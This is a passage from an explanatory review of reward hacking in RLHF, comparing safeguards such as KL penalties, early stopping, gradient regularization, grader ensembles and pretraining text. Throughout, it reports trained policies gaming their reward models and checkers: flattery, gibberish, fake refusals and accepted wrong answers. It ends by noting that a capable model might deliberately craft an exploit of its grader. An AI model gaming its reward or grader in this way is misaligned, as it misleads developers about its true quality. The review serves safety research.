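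This is stronger evidence that the penalty helps than the 2026 sweep with a 14-billion-parameter judge, where the penalty made little difference. One possible reason for the difference is that math problems have right answers, so a correct solution can earn the maximum reward, whereas open-ended chat responses have no such maximum. On math problems, the penalty therefore only has to make the exploit score lower than a solution the policy can already write.

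### Stopping early instead

To separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of early stopping, researchers can train one policy without a penalty, save it at many points, and compare the best saved version with the best penalized policy. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same gold score at the same KL divergence.

The chat results in the table suggest the opposite. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs early, based on the win rate during training, yet the penalty added another 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because they searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, which gave the penalized method more attempts. The comparisons also differed, because Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Ackermann and colleagues compared the best policy from each method.

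Early stopping also requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't exploiting. In the math runs with an LLM judge, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores rose. A developer could have stopped at the peak by checking the policy's answers against the correct ones, but not by watching the judge's scores alone.

### Penalizing steep rewards

The last column of the table shows a method that does not refer to the starting model at all. Gradient regularization maximizes

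J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the second term. The gradient is large where a small change to the parameters changes the reward a lot. The method therefore favors policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters do. To estimate the extra term, it computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. This raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one setup, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

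Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all seven rows, so staying close to the pretrained model is not the only way to limit exploits. Gradient size may also serve as a warning, since it rose when the unregularized policy began to exploit the judge.

Resetting the reference policy during training has, in theory, the same optimum as using a fixed reference with a smaller β. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter summarizer, no value of β matched the gold scores they got with resets. The path that training takes therefore matters as well as the optimum.

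Gradient regularization doesn't help where a reward is flat but wrong, as it might be for flattery. If a reward model overrates every flattering answer by about the same amount, small changes to a flattering policy hardly alter its score, so the method has little gradient to penalize.

### Exploits too rare to sample

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the policy has sampled. If an exploit has a probability of 10⁻¹², the expected number of times it appears in 2 million episodes is

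2,000,000 × 10⁻¹² = 0.000002.

If it never appears, the reward model never scores it, and its high score has no effect on training.

In the opening section's worked example, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 wrote gibberish in 99.85% of its responses, although the starting probability of gibberish was 10⁻¹². That calculation covers every possible response, but training learns only from the responses it samples. A response's expected contribution to an update is proportional to its probability times its advantage. At the start, that product is about 0.09 for flattery and 9 × 10⁻¹² for gibberish. Training would almost certainly have made the policy flattering without discovering the gibberish.

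The argument fails if partial versions of the exploit also earn extra reward. Suppose an exploit combines four habits, each of which appears independently in one response out of a thousand, so all four appear together with probability 10⁻¹². If only the full combination scores well, the policy almost certainly never samples it in 2 million episodes, and training can't reinforce it. But if each habit raises the score by itself, training can reinforce the habits separately, because the policy samples each one about 2,000 times. Once the policy always shows one habit, the probability of the full combination rises to 10⁻⁹. Once it always shows three, the probability is one in a thousand, and training can reinforce the full combination.

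The GPT-2 run without a penalty probably followed such a path. The string it settled on contained eleven words and punctuation marks. If each had an average probability of one in a hundred under the starting model, the whole string had a probability of 10⁻²². No run would sample that by chance, but the sentiment classifier probably raised the reward a little for each cheerful word along the way. The penalized run used the same classifier and also learned only from its own samples, yet it stayed fluent, so the difference came from the penalty rather than from sampling.

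In Clay and colleagues' experiments, models that hardly ever produced the movie quotation needed partial credit to learn it, which supports the other half of the argument. A direct test for exploits would insert a known exploit into the training batches and check whether the policy adopts it. Anthropic's experiment with synthetic documents about cheating on coding tests came close to this.

### Why training on samples stays close

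Sampling also limits how far a policy moves when it does learn something. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why models forget fewer skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Performance on older tasks stayed almost unchanged in these runs but fell substantially in the supervised ones.

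The KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods in a toy image task, and 71% in the language models. The toy task was to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. Reinforcement learning found one near the base model, while supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels ended further away. Supervised training on labels calculated to be both correct and as close as possible to the base model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

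Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four objectives on the science questions to test whether the closeness came from learning on sampled responses or from being penalized for wrong ones.

| Objective | Source of responses | Learns from wrong responses | Movement from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The policy itself | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The policy itself | No | Small |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed dataset | No | Large |
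| SimPO | Fixed dataset | Yes | Large |

Both methods that used the policy's own samples stayed close to the starting model, whether or not they learned from mistakes. This is the most direct ablation of sampling so far.

The theory behind it starts from the log(1/p) rule, under which keeping only the successful samples gives the closest policy that always succeeds. The paper proves that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy the model can represent, provided that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure and certain other conditions hold. One of these is that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. Neural networks may not meet this condition.

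This could limit an exploit. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves a problem honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats successfully in 0.1% and fails in the rest, and that a checker accepts both kinds of success. Among policies that always pass, the one closest to the base model cheats in about 1% of attempts and has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. A policy that always cheats also earns full reward, but its KL divergence is 6.9 nats, so the theorem predicts that training won't converge to it.

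The protection from staying close to the base model depends on honest success and cheating earning the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded true success, so their experiments contained no exploits to find. A reward model gives graded scores, and if it scores cheating even slightly higher, the policy with the highest average reward always cheats. Closeness to the base model then doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

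### Errors shared across prompts

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested what happens when a checker rewards some wrong answers. They trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The model's answer was always one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. They measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the problems.

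Since both accepted answers earn the same reward, the formula for the optimal penalized policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The wrong answer's share of their combined probability should therefore stay at its starting value, about 13%, for any β. Training without a penalty changed that share. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16%, with wide variation between runs.

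This happened because one network answered all the problems. Suppose the checker accepts "37" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Each time the model tries "37" on one of those 63, the update makes that answer less likely there and, because the problems share parameters, on the first problem too. If the checker accepts "37" for every problem, all the updates make it more likely. The effect of sharing disappeared when the team gave each problem its own copy of the network.

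A policy can become more likely to give a response to one prompt because it sampled that response to another, which complicates the sampling argument. An exploit that works on many prompts therefore has many more chances to spread than its probability on any single prompt suggests.

A KL penalty pulls the share of accepted answers that are wrong back toward its starting value, whether training has raised or lowered it. In the runs where each wrong answer worked on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 completely canceled training's helpful reduction in this share, and true accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. If the policy always gave an accepted answer, a 13% wrong share would put accuracy at about 0.87. So about two-thirds of the loss came from the restored errors, and the rest from the penalty holding back learning. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the base model's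 mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach.

The team planted the errors during supervised training, and each error was a single fixed string. An exploit in a real language model can take many forms, and nobody has yet measured how widely an exploit must work before training amplifies it.

### Smaller steps

PPO's clipping and a low learning rate both limit how much a policy changes in one update. Testing whether clipping prevents reward exploits would require comparing runs with and without it while holding the reward model, KL penalty and amount of training constant. None of the studies discussed here did this. Schulman and colleagues' comparison on simulated robot tasks shows that clipping can stabilize training, but those tasks had no flawed reward model to exploit.

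Indirect evidence suggests that clipping isn't essential. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping never applied, but their penalized policies still improved. Clipping also isn't sufficient, because the GPT-2 policy that learned to write gibberish was trained with PPO, which uses clipping.

The learning rate may matter more. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, Li and colleagues found that tripling the learning rate increased the average rise in the wrong share from 3 to 60 percentage points. The checker's reward was almost the same at both rates, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the problem. Because the model was so small, the result shows that the learning rate can matter but not how much it matters in RLHF.

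### Better graders and ensembles

Researchers have often tested a reward model's contribution by changing it while keeping the policy training fixed. In the experiments described earlier, larger reward models, more comparisons and retraining on new responses all delayed or softened the decline in quality, but none removed it in every setting. In the toy multiplication task, Li and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the same number of errors from a checker. One removed an error shared by all the problems, and the other removed a different error from each problem. Accuracy after training was 8 points higher with the first correction than with the second at the standard learning rate, and 38 points higher at the higher rate, so the number of errors a grader makes is a poor guide to the damage they will do.

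Ensembles were an early attempt to get a better grader without new labels. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the lowest. If five models each have a 10% chance of overrating a worthless response, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. If they all make the same errors, the chance is still 10%.

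Using labels from a simulated rater, Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, with every member missing several real exploits. The paper distinguishes models that differ only in fine-tuning from models that were also pretrained separately. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share its internal representations, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are free of errors from pretraining.

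Later work mostly tried to make ensembles more efficient or more varied. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers shared one network among several small output layers, and others gave each member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The adapters worked better against reward hacking. Others averaged the parameters of several reward models into one. More recent designs use a mixture of experts, in which the network sends each input to specialized parts, though this generally makes scoring slower.

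Shared errors remain a problem for LLM judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on math problems with language models as evaluators. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, just as with a single evaluator. The policy had learned strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

### Pretraining text in the updates

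Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning. Their objective was

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z),

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets its weight. The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well.

Pretraining data was mixed into RLHF training because RLHF alone had lowered scores on some public language tests, a loss often called the alignment tax. The mix greatly reduced these losses but barely changed which answers labelers preferred. It also didn't replace the KL penalty, since the policies that received poor ratings without the penalty (β = 0) had been trained with the mix. A complete ablation would also include policies with neither safeguard.

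The KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, including any gibberish, while the pretraining term is averaged only over existing text. A policy could therefore predict web pages well and still answer every user with nonsense, as long as it could distinguish user prompts from web pages.

Alibaba trained its Qwen models with both a KL penalty and a pretraining term. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a KL coefficient of 0.04 and reports that too much weight on pretraining text interfered with learning from the reward model, while too little hardly reduced the alignment tax. With that reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not coding and math skills.

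### Runs that nobody publishes

People also prevent degenerate outputs by reading samples and discarding bad runs. The effect of this screening is especially hard to separate from that of the KL penalty because both would produce the same pattern. A reviewer notices repeated words at once but may like a longer or more flattering answer. If developers discarded every run that ended in gibberish and kept the rest, released models would be fluent and flattering even if the penalty had no effect.

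To measure the effect, developers would have to fix their settings and stopping point in advance, then release samples from every run. No major developer appears to have done this. Gwern's account of his music experiments is unusual because it describes repeated collapses, whereas a company would probably have reported only the settings that finally worked.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in which the checker always accepted a particular wrong answer ten times, and reported every result. After training, the share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. A team that trained only one model could easily have concluded that the flawed checker was harmless.

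Published settings are similarly biased. Ouyang and colleagues' best β came from a sweep in which other values did badly, and a reader who saw only the final model would not know how narrow the workable range was. Closed laboratories often publish less, as OpenAI did for the flattering GPT-4o update. The rarity of gibberish in released models therefore doesn't show how rare it is in training.

### The safeguards compared

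| Safeguard | Test that would isolate it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Same reward and training length, with β varied down to zero | Prevented gibberish in GPT-2 and a collapse with a small LLM judge; made little difference with a 14B judge |
| Early stopping | Best saved version of an unpenalized run against the best penalized policy | As good as the penalty for Gao and colleagues; worse for Ackermann and colleagues |
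| Clipped or smaller updates | Same run without clipping, or at several learning rates | Clipping untested; a higher learning rate amplified a shared error in a toy model |
| Learning from sampled responses | Same task with sampled and with fixed responses | Kept policies closer to the base model; did not stop GPT-2 from reaching gibberish |
| Larger or retrained reward model | Same policy training with different reward models | Delayed or softened the decline |
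| Ensemble of graders | One grader against several | Reduced exploitation, but shared errors remained |
| Pretraining text | With and without the text, at each β | Protected other skills; hardly changed labelers' preferences |
| Gradient regularization | Same run with a KL penalty, this method or neither | Better than the penalty in one study of small models |
| Inspection of runs | Settings fixed in advance and every run released | Not measured |

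These safeguards can also substitute for one another, which makes single ablations hard to interpret. If either a KL penalty or careful early stopping would prevent a failure on its own, removing only one has no visible effect. Removing both might show that at least one was essential.

### Does training search for exploits?

AI safety researchers disagree about what the rarity of gibberish shows. One side treats the training process as an adversary that will find any flaw in the reward model, given enough optimization. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), posted by Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR AI, applies this view to many proposals for safe AI that use helper models, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. The post argues that these proposals will fail if the main system exploits its helpers, and it expects the helpers to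 be exploitable. It rates the risk as high for RLHF but low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system has little incentive to exploit anything.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, deny that training searches for inputs that fool the grader. The sampling argument supports them. A search algorithm can compare arbitrary texts and pick the one with the highest score, but reinforcement learning only adjusts the policy's tendencies based on the responses the policy produces. A policy therefore won't necessarily learn to write a worthless text just because that text would get a very high score.

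In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training also found far fewer exploits than a deliberate search. But GPT-2's gibberish and the Llama policy's fake refusals emerged without any instruction to find errors. Ordinary training is a weak search, but it can still find an exploit when partial versions of that exploit earn some reward.

In the discussion under Gleave's post, one commenter argued that fresh human labels largely remove the need for a robust reward model. If the policy begins to exploit the reward model, raters see the resulting outputs and mark them down, and retraining corrects the error. The reward model then only has to be accurate for the policy's current responses, not for every possible text. In this view, a fragile reward model wastes labels but isn't otherwise dangerous, as long as the outputs don't fool the raters.

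Gleave agreed in part, and expected that standard RLHF would probably work given enough labels and tuning. His main doubt was how many labels that would take. The number might stay manageable if each correction also fixes many similar exploits, but it could grow exponentially if raters have to correct most exploits one by one, and the policy might keep moving from one exploit to the next. He also worried that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily could teach a policy something that later corrections would hide rather than remove. The commenter replied that failures of this kind should appear early and look harmless, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix them.

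Later experiments give each of them some support. Bukharin and colleagues' repaired reward models resisted further attacks, which suggests that corrections can generalize, but Gwern and Baldo and colleagues saw new exploits replace the ones they had corrected. Developers may also collect few fresh labels. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

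Gleave suggested returning the policy to its last saved version whenever raters find an exploit, then repeating that stage with the corrected reward model. The policy would keep none of the behavior it had learned from the faulty reward. Wolf and colleagues' results support a similar approach, restarting each round from the supervised model.

The sampling argument may weaken as models improve. It assumes that exploits are improbable before training, which is reasonable for a strange string that a policy could only find by chance. But a model that can reason about how its grader works might write a successful exploit on its first attempt.
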